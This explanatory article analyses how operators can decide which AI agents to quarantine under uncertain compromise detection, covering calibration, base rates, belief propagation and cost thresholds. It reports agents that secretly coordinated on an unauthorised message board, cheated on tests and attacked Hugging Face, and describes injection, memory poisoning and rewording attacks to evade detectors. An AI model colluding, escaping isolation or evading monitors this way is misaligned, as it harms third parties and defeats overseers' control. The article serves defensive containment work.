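# Which AI agents to quarantine when detection of compromise is uncertain

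## The decision an operator faces

Quarantining an AI agent means cutting it off from the other agents, tools and accounts it works with, because it may be acting for an attacker or following a strategy that nobody authorised. Computer security teams have long disconnected infected machines in the same way. Deciding what to quarantine is harder when one operator runs hundreds or thousands of agents that exchange messages and files, and when the detector is often wrong. The operator loses useful work by isolating a healthy agent, but leaving a compromised one in place gives it time to do damage and perhaps compromise other agents.

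An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows the difficulty at scale. The company was testing how well its models can exploit software flaws, using tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another. Some agents began leaving notes for each other in an internal service for downloading software, and the notes grew into an unauthorised message board. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board. They left much of the sorting to AI agents and sometimes caught those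 agents' mistakes late, so the figures are estimates.

Wijk and colleagues tracked separately whether each agent read the board, wrote on it and joined the attack. An operator who assumed that every agent on the board was attacking Hugging Face would have been wrong about some 500 of the 1,200. (Many of the 500 were probably helping one another cheat on their tests, which an operator might also want to stop.) Early on 11 July, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. Within hours, after one agent reported a breakthrough, the share climbed past 90%, though some agents may have joined only briefly. A few refused outright. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that "walked away" after seeing what the others were doing. Using the board was therefore weak evidence of participation before dawn and strong evidence by the afternoon,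 but it was never proof.

### Agents and the contact graph

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into its underlying model, its role (the instructions that define its job), its memory and its tools. Containment must also account for a fifth part, the agent's credentials, which are the keys and tokens it uses to prove its identity to services. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies warn that attackers can steal credentials if an organisation protects them badly or shares them among agents.

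"Agent" here means one running session. Thousands of sessions can use the same model, with the same weights (the numbers it learned in training). *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) points out that one session can be compromised while another is clean, because they have processed different text.

In the contact graph, the nodes are agents and the links are the channels through which one agent can influence another. The links have a direction. A planner that sends orders to a worker can influence the worker, but the worker can influence the planner only if the planner reads its replies. Wu and colleagues distinguish the paths that content could take from actual contacts, in which one agent takes in something another has produced. An operator usually draws the graph from the system's design, which can be wrong about both the possible paths and the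 actual contacts.

Wu and colleagues looked for unplanned links between agents in 14 deployments of public agent tests. In one, two agents in separate containers (software environments meant to be self-contained) shared a default network, and the researchers passed three test markers from one agent to the other. When they switched off the receiver's network, the transfer failed. A second deployment gave each session its own network and blocked the same route. OpenAI's July evaluations were supposed to have no links between agents.

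### How an agent becomes compromised

An agent is compromised when its behaviour now serves an attacker's instructions or an unauthorised strategy. This can happen through injected instructions, which an attacker hides in an email, web page or document that the agent reads, or through poisoned memory, where a false entry in the agent's stored notes comes back in later tasks. A malicious tool can also compromise an agent by returning instructions along with its results. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists hostile agent extensions in public registries, and one case in which a destructive instruction got into an official release of the Amazon Q extension.

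The remaining route, which needs no attacker, is that an agent can pick up an unsafe strategy from another agent's work, as happened on the message board. Wu and colleagues tested this by having a model with weakened safeguards begin a harmful task and stop just before the harmful step. They then gave the unfinished work to a second agent and told it only to continue. Across 20 scenarios and four model set-ups, the second agents did harm in 0–5% of ordinary tasks and 40–95% of inherited ones. The rate of harm was also 5 to 45 percentage points higher with inherited work than with a direct request for the same act. Because the researchers created the unsafe histories deliberately and ran each scenario once per condition, the results show how susceptible an agent is once exposed, but not how often exposure happens or whether the second agent would pass the strategy on.

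An attack source is a compromised agent that the attacker controls or reached first. A carrier is a stored object, such as a file, a memory entry or a message board, that can compromise the agents that read it. An infected agent is one compromised by content from another agent or from a carrier. In July 2026 there was no outside attacker. The nearest thing to a source was the agent that opened the message board with a request for help, and the board was the carrier.

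The distinction matters because infected agents and carriers keep working after the source is gone. Zhou and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when a defence dealt only with the sources and not the infected agents.

### The four actions

An operator who suspects an agent can leave it running, rate-limit it, reset it or isolate it. Isolation and quarantine mean the same thing here. The actions differ in what they do to the agent's parts:

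| Action | Messages | Credentials | Memory | Processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave running | Flow as before | Stay valid | Keeps growing | Run on |
| Rate limit | Become fewer or slower | Stay valid, with fewer uses per hour | Keeps growing, more slowly | Run on, often waiting |
| Reset | Stop, then resume | Need replacing, or a stolen key still works | Returns to a known clean state | End and restart |
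| Isolate | Stop in both directions | Stop working | Stays intact for inspection | Freeze, or run with no way out |

Leaving an agent running is also a decision, and it can have serious consequences. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual network activity, and responders traced it to an evaluation whose agents were using an improvised message board. According to the company's technical report, the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The attack on Hugging Face came two weeks later, from a new run that used a new board.

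A rate limit gives the operator more time without ending the agent's work. *Optional Traps* (2026), a study in which groups of agents attacked a server that held decoy credentials, contains an accidental example. In one run, six agents had to share a single local model server, and each managed only about five turns in three minutes. That shortage contained them, and the defence under test contributed little.

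A reset removes whatever the agent has taken in, which helps when the compromise is in its context or memory. It doesn't remove a carrier, such as a message board, that the agent will read again. During the incident, some of OpenAI's containers reset themselves, which returned an agent to an earlier state but left its messages on the board. These resets also destroyed evidence by erasing parts of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues later needed. Clearing the board wasn't enough either. OpenAI wiped the first one when it rebuilt the software service in early July, but agents had made another by 8 July, the day after evaluations resumed. OpenAI notes that the model behind these agents had been in training while the first board existed. If the tendency is in the model's weights, it will still be there when a new session starts.

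Isolation keeps the agent's state and cuts its connections. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) builds it from two kinds of switch: holds, which reversibly pause a task, its output or a queued message, and revocations, which permanently withdraw a permission or a credential. How precisely an operator can isolate agents depends on decisions made long before the alarm, such as whether agents share an identity or credential. Each agent in *Optional Traps* had its own signed identity, so the defence could revoke three agents' access within a minute of serving them the bait and refuse their next 58 requests while the others kept access. OpenAI's agents had shared one credential for the software service, and revoking a shared credential shuts out everyone who uses it.

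The same study includes a false quarantine, the isolation of an agent that is not compromised. The agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it came across the decoy, chose it instead, and lost its access.

In practice, responders combine these actions. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI shut down six groups of processes that the agents had created, disabled 311 repositories that carried board messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. It also rebuilt compromised machines, and over the following days it locked away the weights of the models involved.

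### The problem stated formally

Let *G* be the contact graph, with one node for each agent. Agent *i* has a true state xᵢ, which is 1 if the agent is compromised and 0 if it is not. The operator cannot see xᵢ. What the operator has is a suspicion score sᵢ, a detector's number for how compromised the agent looks, which is not yet a probability. For each agent the operator picks an action aᵢ from the four above, at a cost cᵢ(aᵢ). Most of that cost is the useful work that the action stops, and it varies a great deal: pausing an agent that takes notes is cheap, while pausing the one that assigns everybody's tasks may halt the whole system. The aim is to choose the actions that make this sum as small as possible:

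Σ cᵢ(aᵢ) + E[ H(a, x, G) | s ]

The first term adds up the losses caused by the actions. *H* is the harm that compromised agents still do after the actions take effect, including harm done by agents they later convert, and E[ … | s ] is its expected value given the scores.

The operator also has limited time to act. Zhan and colleagues count an action as useful only if it would take effect before the harm, with a safety margin to spare. They ran a smart-home service in which a planner had supplied a corrupted schedule. When the alert came late, a median of 13 bad lamp commands could still be prevented, and the first was due a median of 7.6 seconds later. A control command to the busiest site could take 2.3 seconds to arrive. Human responders work over longer periods, and a rule can set in advance what they do if they are still unsure when time runs out. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause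 the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The problem is hard because *H* cannot be split into a separate part for each agent. The value of isolating an agent depends on whether the agents that feed it are still running and on who reads its output. Zhan and colleagues can compute a good place to cut because their system takes the origin of the corruption as given, but an operator with an unreliable detector has to choose where to cut without knowing that origin.

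### Why the obvious rules fall short

Isolating the agents with the highest risk scores doesn't account for how many agents are compromised or for what a flagged agent has already passed on. *Before Agents Speak* (2026) uses a version of this rule against hallucination, the spread of confident errors, which is a milder problem than attack. It ranks agents by risk and cuts the outgoing links of the top few, a number set beforehand that defaults to one. In the smart-home test, rejecting the planner's schedule after the assistant had read it prevented none of the 13 bad commands. Blocking every device command prevented all 13, but also blocked commands from an unrelated automation agent that was working properly.

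Agents further down the chain may not look suspicious yet. Detectors that judge agents by their output have to wait for some output, and *SAIGuard* (2026) warns that the damage may be irreversible by then. *PropGuard* (2026) tries to compensate by instructing its inspector, a language model, to follow links out from suspicious agents even when the neighbours' scores are only moderate. This is a sensible correction because the scores alone are not enough.

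Another rule is to isolate the best-connected agents, since they can reach the most others. This rule ignores whether those agents are compromised, and stopping the busiest agents tends to disrupt the most work. The July incident counts against this rule too. One long-running agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. It would have topped most rankings on 10 July. Yet Wijk and colleagues found that it was not a main coordinator of the attack, which other agents organised the next day. Removing it might have slowed the attack, but nobody knows by how much. The agents were connected through the board, which a ranking of agents leaves out.

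The two rules can also lead to opposite decisions. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 and nobody reads what it writes, while another scores 0.4 and writes to a memory that fifty agents use. Isolating the second agent is probably a mistake if the detector gives 0.4 to a third of all healthy agents, but that agent may be the most urgent case in the system if healthy agents almost never score that high.

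## Turning suspicion scores into probabilities of compromise

To choose between quarantining an agent that scores 0.9 and one that scores 0.4, an operator needs to know how likely each is to be compromised. Suspicion scores tend to be higher for compromised agents, but a score alone doesn't give that probability, which also depends on how common compromise is and on what the neighbouring agents have been doing.

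### Where scores come from

Some detectors learn what an agent normally does and score departures from it. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests different measurements for different jobs, such as outbound email for a customer-support agent and commands executed for a coding agent. Generic thresholds would cause false alarms for some agents and miss attacks on others. These scores measure how unusual an agent's behaviour is, so an uncompromised agent can also score high when it starts a new assignment.

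Content classifiers read the text that an agent takes in or stores, and score how much it resembles an injected instruction. Many, such as Meta's Prompt Guard 2, are small language models trained on labelled attacks. Their last step scales the output to between 0 and 1, so the score looks like a probability whether or not it matches how often such text contains an injected instruction. Operators can also ask a general-purpose model to act as a judge and give a probability.

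A graph neural network scores an agent from its own output and the output of the agents it exchanges messages with. *PropGuard* uses one to give each agent a risk score between 0 and 1 in every round of conversation. It uses the score only to guide where the inspector starts its search and which agents it looks at next, and leaves the verdict to a later diagnosis.

### Why 0.8 need not mean 80%

A score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the agents that score about 0.8 turn out to be compromised. Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026), in *From Detection to Decision*, checked the calibration of prompt-injection detectors on 47,611 texts that had not been used for any tuning. One detector, Jev, is a commercial model trained by its maker specifically to produce calibrated probabilities. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, Jev missed 65% of the attacks and gave the missed ones an average score of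 0.16. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed 93% and gave those an average score of 0.011, which, read as a probability, means about a 1% chance that a text was an attack.

A common repair is temperature scaling. It takes the detector's raw output *z*, divides it by a constant *T* fitted on labelled examples, and converts the result back into a number between 0 and 1 with the logistic function σ:

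p = σ(z / T)

A *T* above 1 pulls extreme scores towards 0.5. In Lan and colleagues' test, it raised the average score of the attacks Prompt Guard missed from 0.011 to 0.29, which is less overconfident. But it can't change the order of the scores, so an attack that ranked below a harmless text still does, and Prompt Guard still missed the same attacks.

Published calibration figures can also hide confidently missed attacks, the errors an operator cares about most. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts scores into bins and averages the gap between the mean score in each bin and the actual share of attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) found that a Prompt Guard 2 model had an error of only 0.06 on a mixed test set but 0.91 on the attacks alone. This can happen because *m* confidently missed attacks among *N* cases add at most *m*/*N* to the average. If ten agents in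 a fleet of 1,000 were compromised, scoring all ten at zero would add at most 0.01. An operator should therefore look separately at the scores of agents known to be compromised, including any that a security team has attacked for this purpose.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of compromised agents that a detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of healthy agents that it flags. To turn these rates into the probability that a flagged agent is compromised, the operator needs the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as often a result occurs among compromised agents as among healthy ones. This ratio is TPR / FPR for a flag and (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR) for no flag.

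Bayes' rule is simplest in odds, where a probability *p* becomes p / (1 − p):

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence come from the prevalence, the share of agents that are compromised. The rule works for a numerical score as well as a flag. For a score around 0.4, for example, the operator divides the share of compromised agents that score in that range by the share of healthy agents that do. If a third of each group scores around 0.4, the ratio is 1 and the score doesn't change the odds.

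The rule also shows that a well-calibrated score of 0.8 can be wrong in a fleet with a different rate of compromise. Suppose a developer calibrated a detector on test data in which half the agents were compromised. A score of 0.8 there meant odds of 4 to 1, and because the starting odds were even, the likelihood ratio was 4. In a fleet where 1% of agents are compromised, the starting odds are 1 to 99, so the same score gives odds of 4 to 99, or a probability of 3.9%. Lan and colleagues give a similar warning about their own figures, because attacks made up 88% of their test texts, which is unlike any ordinary workload.

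### The base-rate problem

In a group of 1,000 agents, 10 are compromised. A detector flags all 10, along with one in six of the 990 clean agents, or 165. Only 10 of the 175 flagged agents are compromised, so a flagged agent has a 5.7% probability of compromise. In odds form, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the odds of compromise from 1:99 to 6:99. Isolating every flagged agent would quarantine 165 clean ones. The detector is still useful because it clears the other 825 agents, but it can do so only if it never misses a compromised one.

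These rates resemble those of Jev, a real classifier. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a study of attacks that pass between assistants through shared files, used Jev to screen what assistants had written to their long-term memory. Jev caught all 104 memories that carried the main version of the attack and flagged 4 of 24 benign ones. However, the study chose those 24 because they looked like instructions, such as "Remember to verify crash-cart expiry every Monday". Jev flagged none of 104 ordinary memories, so the rate of 4 in 24 does not apply to a whole fleet. If one healthy agent in ten held an instruction-like memory, Jev would flag about 16 of the 990 healthy agents, and 38% of its flags would be correct.

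The number of false positives depended heavily on the wording of the question. When the researchers first asked whether a memory contained instructions aimed at the assistant, Jev flagged all 24 of the benign ones. It flagged only 4 when they asked whether the instructions seemed to come from someone other than the user. Zero flags in 104 ordinary memories does not rule out a substantial false positive rate. A detector with a true rate of nearly 3% would produce that result one time in twenty, and 3% of this fleet is almost 30 agents.

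Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to computer security. Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, with two intrusions that leave ten records each. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At one false alarm per 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Changing the detection rate had a much smaller effect. At the lower false alarm rate, reducing detection from 100% to 70% cut the share of real alarms from 66% to 58%. Axelsson also expected that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore every alarm.

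Compromise is probably more common among agents in a suspected outbreak than among log records on an ordinary day. But agent detectors usually score single messages or tool results, while the operator decides about whole agents, so false alarms add up. If a detector flags 1% of harmless messages, an agent that reads fifty of them has about a 40% chance of at least one flag. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, measured this effect by replaying the correct tool calls from two public agent tests, so every result was harmless. On one test, a widely used detector flagged 30% of the results, and 69% of the tasks had at least one flagged result.

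Liu compared fifteen detectors in this way. Their false positive rates ran from zero to over 90%, and one detector gave the maximum score to a tool result that read "Password updated." Detectors that raised many false alarms on one agent test tended to do so on the other. Detection rates were less consistent across tests. With the threshold set on each test to allow 1% false positives, the detector that performed best on an older benchmark caught 95% of the attacks there but 2% of those in an agent test. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also reports that some detectors separated attacks from harmless text well overall but did poorly when false positives had to be rare.

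An operator can estimate the false positive rate in the likelihood ratio reasonably well by replaying ordinary work from their own agents through the detector. The true positive rate is harder to estimate because it depends on what the attacker does next, so it is better to use a range of values and check whether the quarantine decision changes within it.

### What the neighbours add

An agent's probability of compromise also depends on the agents it exchanges work with. Suppose a planner (A) sends work to a coder (B), and a tester (C) reads B's output. A has a 1% chance of being compromised. B has a 50% chance if A is compromised and a 1% chance if A is clean, and C depends on B in the same way. The detector flags 90% of compromised agents and 15% of healthy ones, so a flag again has a likelihood ratio of 6. It has flagged A and C but has not yet scored B.

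1. **Update A on its own flag.** Odds of 1 to 99 become 6 to 99, or 5.7%.
2. **Carry that forward to B.** B's probability is 0.057 × 0.5 + 0.943 × 0.01 = 3.8%.
3. **Work back from C's flag.** If B is compromised, C is compromised half the time, and the chance of a flag on C is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 52.5%. If B is clean, the chance is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.15 = 15.75%. The likelihood ratio for B is 52.5 / 15.75 = 3.3. It is lower than 6 because B could be compromised without converting C.
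4. **Combine the two.** B's 3.8% is odds of 0.0395. Multiplying by 3.3 gives 0.132, or a probability of 11.6%.

B is now twice as likely to be compromised as a flagged agent that the operator knows nothing else about, although no detector has looked at it. If the detector then flags B as well, the odds rise sixfold and the probability reaches 44%. Other combinations give quite different answers ("passed" means that the detector scored the agent and did not flag it):

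| Evidence | Probability that B is compromised |
|---|---|
| No scores at all | 1.5% |
| B flagged, A and C not scored | 8.3% |
| B flagged, A and C passed | 3.5% |
| A and C flagged, B not scored | 11.6% |
| A and C flagged, B passed | 1.5% |
| All three flagged | 44% |

Belief propagation combines each agent's own evidence with a summary from every neighbour, then passes a new summary along each link. On a chain or a branching tree, one pass in each direction gives the exact answer. A full version also tracks when each agent might have changed state, because what agent B wrote before it was compromised can't have compromised agent C.

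### Ranking people for tests

The best evidence that such inference helps comes from epidemiology. In *Epidemic mitigation by statistical inference from contact tracing data* (2020, published in PNAS in 2021), Baker, Biazzo and colleagues used it to allocate a limited number of COVID-19 tests in a simulated population of 500,000 people with households, workplaces and random daily contacts. The outbreak began with 50 infected people and spread unchecked for ten days. The simulated health service then tested between 625 and 5,000 people a day, depending on the run, and isolated those who tested positive. In some runs it also quarantined their households.

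Baker and colleagues compared four ways of choosing whom to test. One was random selection, and another was ordinary contact tracing, which ranks people by their number of recent contacts with confirmed cases. The other two ranked people by their estimated probability of infection, using either belief propagation or mean-field inference, a cruder approximation that treats people's states as independent of one another at each step. Belief propagation stopped the epidemic after 75 days with 1,000 tests a day when households were quarantined, and 1,250 tests a day were enough without household quarantine. Both inference methods kept infections well below the level under contact tracing, and mean-field inference nearly matched belief propagation when tests were plentiful.

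Two of the results should encourage an operator with poor information. The inference worked even though it used a much simpler model of the disease than the simulation did. With 2,500 tests a day, belief propagation also stopped the epidemic when tests missed 31% of cases, while contact tracing lost control at a miss rate somewhere above 19%. These results are averages over three runs per setting.

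Baker and colleagues also had other advantages that an operator would lack. They ignored false positives, reasoning that these would only put a few extra people in isolation, but an operator can't ignore them when a detector flags one healthy agent in six. They also had reasonable estimates of how infectious the disease was, whereas the 50% figure in the three-agent example is a guess, and the true value would vary with the model and the attack. Their method performed much worse when 40% of people did not use the tracing app, because those people's contacts were not recorded. Unplanned links between agents, like those Wu and colleagues found, would have the same effect. Bindi, Braunstein and Dall’Asta (2017), in *Predicting epidemic evolution on contact networks from partial observations*, found that the quality of such inference also depends on how many of the observed people are infected,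 which is a problem for an operator with only one or two confirmed cases.

In the simulation, a high rank led to a test, and only a positive result led to isolation, which seems important. *Test allocation based on risk of infection* (2025) ranked people for tests using chains of up to two contacts, and this worked better than random testing and ordinary contact tracing. *Digital proximity tracing on empirical contact networks for pandemic control* (2021) modelled policies that quarantined contacts directly. In that model, tracing contacts of contacts was ineffective, and stricter policies contained the epidemic better but caused large numbers of unnecessary quarantines. The two studies differ in other ways, but they suggest using distant contacts to decide which agents to inspect closely, and being slow to isolate an agent on that basis alone.

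### Detectors that share mistakes

An operator who runs two detectors may be tempted to multiply their likelihood ratios. If each has a ratio of 6, two flags would give 36, and an agent in the fleet of 1,000 would go from 1% to 27%. This is right only if the detectors make their mistakes independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested that assumption on language models that judge which of two answers is better. Among ten judges, the average correlation between errors was ρ = 0.21. They convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

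n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

Better models still made correlated errors. Three leading models from different companies were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for a panel of nine, in which all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect all nine to be wrong on fewer than one item in the whole test.

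None of these judges was looking for compromised agents, and the effective number summarizes lost information, so an operator shouldn't plug it into Bayes' rule. The operator can instead treat the pair of flags as a single result and measure how often it occurs among agents known to be healthy. Suppose both detectors catch every compromised agent, and each flags one healthy agent in six. If they were independent, they would both flag one healthy agent in 36, and the probability of compromise after two flags would be 27%. If they both flag one in twelve, a correlation of 0.4, the likelihood ratio for the pair is 12 and the probability is 11%.

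Combining detectors of different kinds also helps. Hossain and colleagues raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five small open models to six leading ones, because the two groups tended to fail on different items. A content classifier and a network traffic monitor use entirely different data, so their errors may overlap even less, but this too needs checking on healthy agents.

### Counting the same suspicion twice

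Suspicion passed from one agent to another can return to the first and be counted again as new evidence. Belief propagation guards against this by leaving out of each summary whatever the recipient contributed. In the example with all three agents flagged, the correct probability for C is 41%. A program that started from B's 44%, which already includes C's flag, and then applied C's flag again would get 64%.

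Loops in the contact graph cause the same error even in a careful program, because suspicion can pass from B to C to D and back to B. The resulting probabilities are then only approximate and may be too close to 0 or 1. Baker and colleagues found that the most direct way to write down their problem created short loops even where the contacts formed none, so they restructured the calculation to avoid these loops. For agents, the most important step is to give each carrier, such as a shared message board, its own node. Fifty agents that use one board then need only fifty links, whereas linking every pair of agents would take 1,225 and fill the graph with loops.

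Some input scores can also cause double counting. A graph neural network's score already reflects what an agent's neighbours wrote, so feeding it into belief propagation uses the neighbours twice. The inputs should be scores based on each agent's own behaviour. Copied text can also cause double counting, though less obviously. If a classifier wrongly flags a harmless sentence in A's plan, it will probably flag it again when B and C quote it, so one mistake produces three flags. This violates the assumption in Baker and colleagues' method that test results are independent once each person's true state is known. An operator can reduce the problem by tracing each flagged passage to where it first appeared and counting it once.

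### When prevalence changes

The share of compromised agents can change faster than anyone recalibrates a detector. In July 2026, the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90% within a few hours. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 6 would have meant a 60% probability that an agent was taking part at the start of that rise, and 98% at the end. Agents that never used the board had a much lower starting probability, so a single figure for the whole fleet would have been too coarse.

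The number of flags gives a rough running estimate of prevalence. If π is the prevalence, the expected share of flagged agents is π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR, and so:

π = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the fleet of 1,000, 175 flags correspond to a prevalence of 1%. If the count rises to 250, the estimated prevalence rises to 10%, and the probability that a flagged agent is compromised rises from 5.7% to 40%. Smaller changes can't be detected from the count because chance alone typically moves the number of false flags by about 12 in either direction, which is more than the 10 compromised agents the operator started with.

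A jump in flags may also come from a change in the false positive rate. Liu found that removing the field labels from tool results cut one detector's false positive rate from 20% to 7% without affecting how many attacks it caught at its default threshold, so a software update that added such labels could look like an outbreak. Inspecting a random sample of agents, whatever their scores, helps to distinguish a real outbreak from a rise in false positives. Thoroughly inspecting 100 random agents should find about one compromised agent if 1% of all agents are compromised, and about ten if 10% are.

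### Attackers who manipulate scores

An attacker who knows roughly what a detector responds to can try to stay below its threshold. When Biswas moved three detectors from a clean benchmark to other kinds of attack, the attacks they missed had average scores of about 0.01 or less. When a program reworded attacks as innocuous prose, the detectors missed nearly all of them. Similarly, the memory classifier in *Share-Borne AI Virus* flagged only one of five memories that contained a false belief but no instruction. Detectors based on normal behaviour are also vulnerable to a slower approach. Axelsson noted that an attacker can teach such a system to treat illegitimate activity as ordinary.

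Operators should limit how far a low score can clear an agent. If a detector catches 90% of compromised agents and flags 15% of healthy ones, the absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.12, which is strong evidence of health. If attackers have cut the detection rate to 30%, the ratio is 0.82, and a clean result is almost no evidence. For agents whose compromise would do serious damage, it is safer to assume a ratio near 0.82 unless the operator has recently tested the detector against someone trying to evade it. AWS recommends behavioural baselines that adapt to normal variation, which reduces false alarms, but these could also adapt to an attacker who changes an agent's behaviour slowly. Also comparing behaviour against a frozen baseline from a trusted period would catch some of these attacks.

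An attacker can also try to get healthy agents flagged, so that the operator does the damage by isolating them. This may be easier, because many classifiers respond to text that merely looks like an instruction, and anyone who can email an agent can supply such text. To defend against this, the operator should separate evidence about what an agent received from evidence about what it did. A suspicious message is evidence against the sender, and it counts against the recipient only to the extent that such messages usually succeed. If twenty agents are flagged within a minute and all the flagged text came from one account, the operator should cut off that account first, then check what the agents did after receiving the text before isolating any of them.

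## Setting thresholds from the costs of acting and waiting

The probability of compromise that justifies acting against an agent depends on how much harm the agent could still do and on the downsides of each possible response. An agent with a 20% chance of being compromised may be worth isolating if it can delete a customer database, but worth leaving alone if it only tidies meeting notes.

### The rule for one agent

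Suppose that an agent is compromised with probability *p*, and that a compromised agent would do harm *H* if nobody acted. An action costs *c* and averts a share *e* of the harm. Its expected cost is:

c + (1 − e)pH

The operator calculates the expected cost of every available action and chooses the action with the lowest. Leaving the agent running has no direct cost but prevents no harm, so its expected cost is pH.

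This is a case of a general rule from *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) for decisions in which some mistakes are worse than others. The rule can justify acting against an agent that is probably healthy, just as a bank may refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

In the following example, *H* is 100. The numbers are invented, and the unit could be dollars or hours of work, as long as it is the same throughout.

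| Action | Cost (c) | Share of harm averted (e) | Expected cost | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave running | 0 | 0 | 100p | below 3.3% |
| Rate limit | 2 | 0.6 | 2 + 40p | 3.3% to 30% |
| Reset | 8 | 0.8 | 8 + 20p | 30% to 80% |
| Isolate | 20 | 0.95 | 20 + 5p | above 80% |

Each threshold is the extra cost of the stronger action divided by the extra harm it averts:

p* = (c₂ − c₁) / ((e₂ − e₁)H)

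Moving from a reset to isolation costs 12 more and averts another 15% of the harm, so it is worthwhile only when *p* is above 12/15, or 80%. If isolation were the only tool, the operator would compare it with doing nothing, and the threshold would be 20/95, or 21%. Milder actions therefore raise the threshold for isolation considerably, because they avert most of the harm at much lower cost. An operator who can only switch agents off should expect to do so to many healthy ones.

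The rule also applies to the fleet of 1,000 agents in which a detector flagged 10 compromised agents and 165 healthy ones. Each flagged agent has a 5.7% probability of compromise, so the best response under the rule is a rate limit. Rate-limiting all 175 would cost 750 in total, compared with 1,000 for ignoring the detector and leaving them running, 1,600 for resetting them and 3,550 for isolating them.

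When missing a compromise costs far more than a false alarm, the operator should sometimes act even without a flag. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, analysed a detector that had been tested on simulated air force network traffic. They assumed that failing to respond to an intrusion cost 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. If more than 0.71% of sessions were intrusions, the lowest-cost policy was to treat every session as an intrusion, whatever the detector reported. If almost none were, the lowest-cost policy was to ignore the alarms.

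### Which inputs matter most

Multiplying every cost and harm by the same number leaves the thresholds unchanged, so an operator needs only the ratios. Changing one input at a time in the example gives:

| Change | Leave running below | Rate-limit up to | Reset up to | Isolate above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 30% | 80% | 80% |
| Harm is 200 | 1.7% | 15% | 40% | 40% |
| Harm is 50 | 6.7% | 60% | 100% | Never |
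| Isolation costs 14 | 3.3% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Isolation costs 25 | 3.3% | 30% | 100% | Never |
| Reset averts 70% of harm | 3.3% | 51% | Never used | 51% |

The threshold for isolation is the most fragile. Isolation averts only slightly more harm than a reset, so small changes to either action shift the threshold a lot. The case in the last row is realistic, because a reset leaves carriers in place. If that lowers the harm a reset averts from 80% to 70%, a reset is no longer the best choice at any probability. The threshold for doing anything at all is steadier and depends mainly on *H* and on having a first response that causes little disruption.

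An agent's importance can raise both the harm it could do and the cost of acting against it. In *Toward Cost-Sensitive Modeling for Intrusion Detection and Response*, Lee, Fan and colleagues multiplied both damage and response costs by the importance of the machine, which ranged from 1 point for a Windows workstation to 5 for a firewall or a DNS server (which translates internet names into addresses). If both costs rise by the same factor, the thresholds don't change. They do change when an agent is important to the business but could do little harm, or the reverse. For example, the threshold for isolation should be high for a planner that assigns everybody's tasks but has no access to customer data, and low for a minor agent that holds an administrator's password.

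Operators can also go wrong by measuring costs from different baselines. Elkan criticises a public dataset of German loan applications in which refusing a good customer costs the bank 1 and refusing a bad one costs nothing, although the bank has the same money after either refusal. An operator would make a similar mistake by assigning no cost to isolating a compromised agent that was also doing useful work. In the example, isolation costs *c* whether or not the agent is compromised. If a compromised agent did nothing useful and isolating it cost nothing, the threshold for isolation would fall from 80% to 34%. The right threshold is usually somewhere between the two, since a compromised agent may still do part of its job, and responders spend time on it either way.

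### What a false quarantine costs

The most obvious drawback of acting is lost work, and measurements of it differ widely. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) tested four defences for agent memory on ordinary conversations without attacks. One used a language model to block suspicious messages before the agent stored anything from them, and it blocked 0.4% of messages. Another withheld 2.2% of the stored memories it judged, which affected 15% of questions. A blind audit of 50 withheld memories found good reason to withhold only two. Even so, neither defence measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, though the study could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. Bhowmik contrasts this with AgentDojo, a public test of agents, in which a detector's false positives cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69% to 41.5%. Losing the result of a tool call can end a task,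 whereas an agent seldom needs any one memory out of ten.

A rule can also stop the most valuable work. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) describes a monitoring system with a rule that ended long runs, on the theory that the agent was stuck. The developers switched the rule off when they found that 97.4% of tasks longer than 15 steps succeeded.

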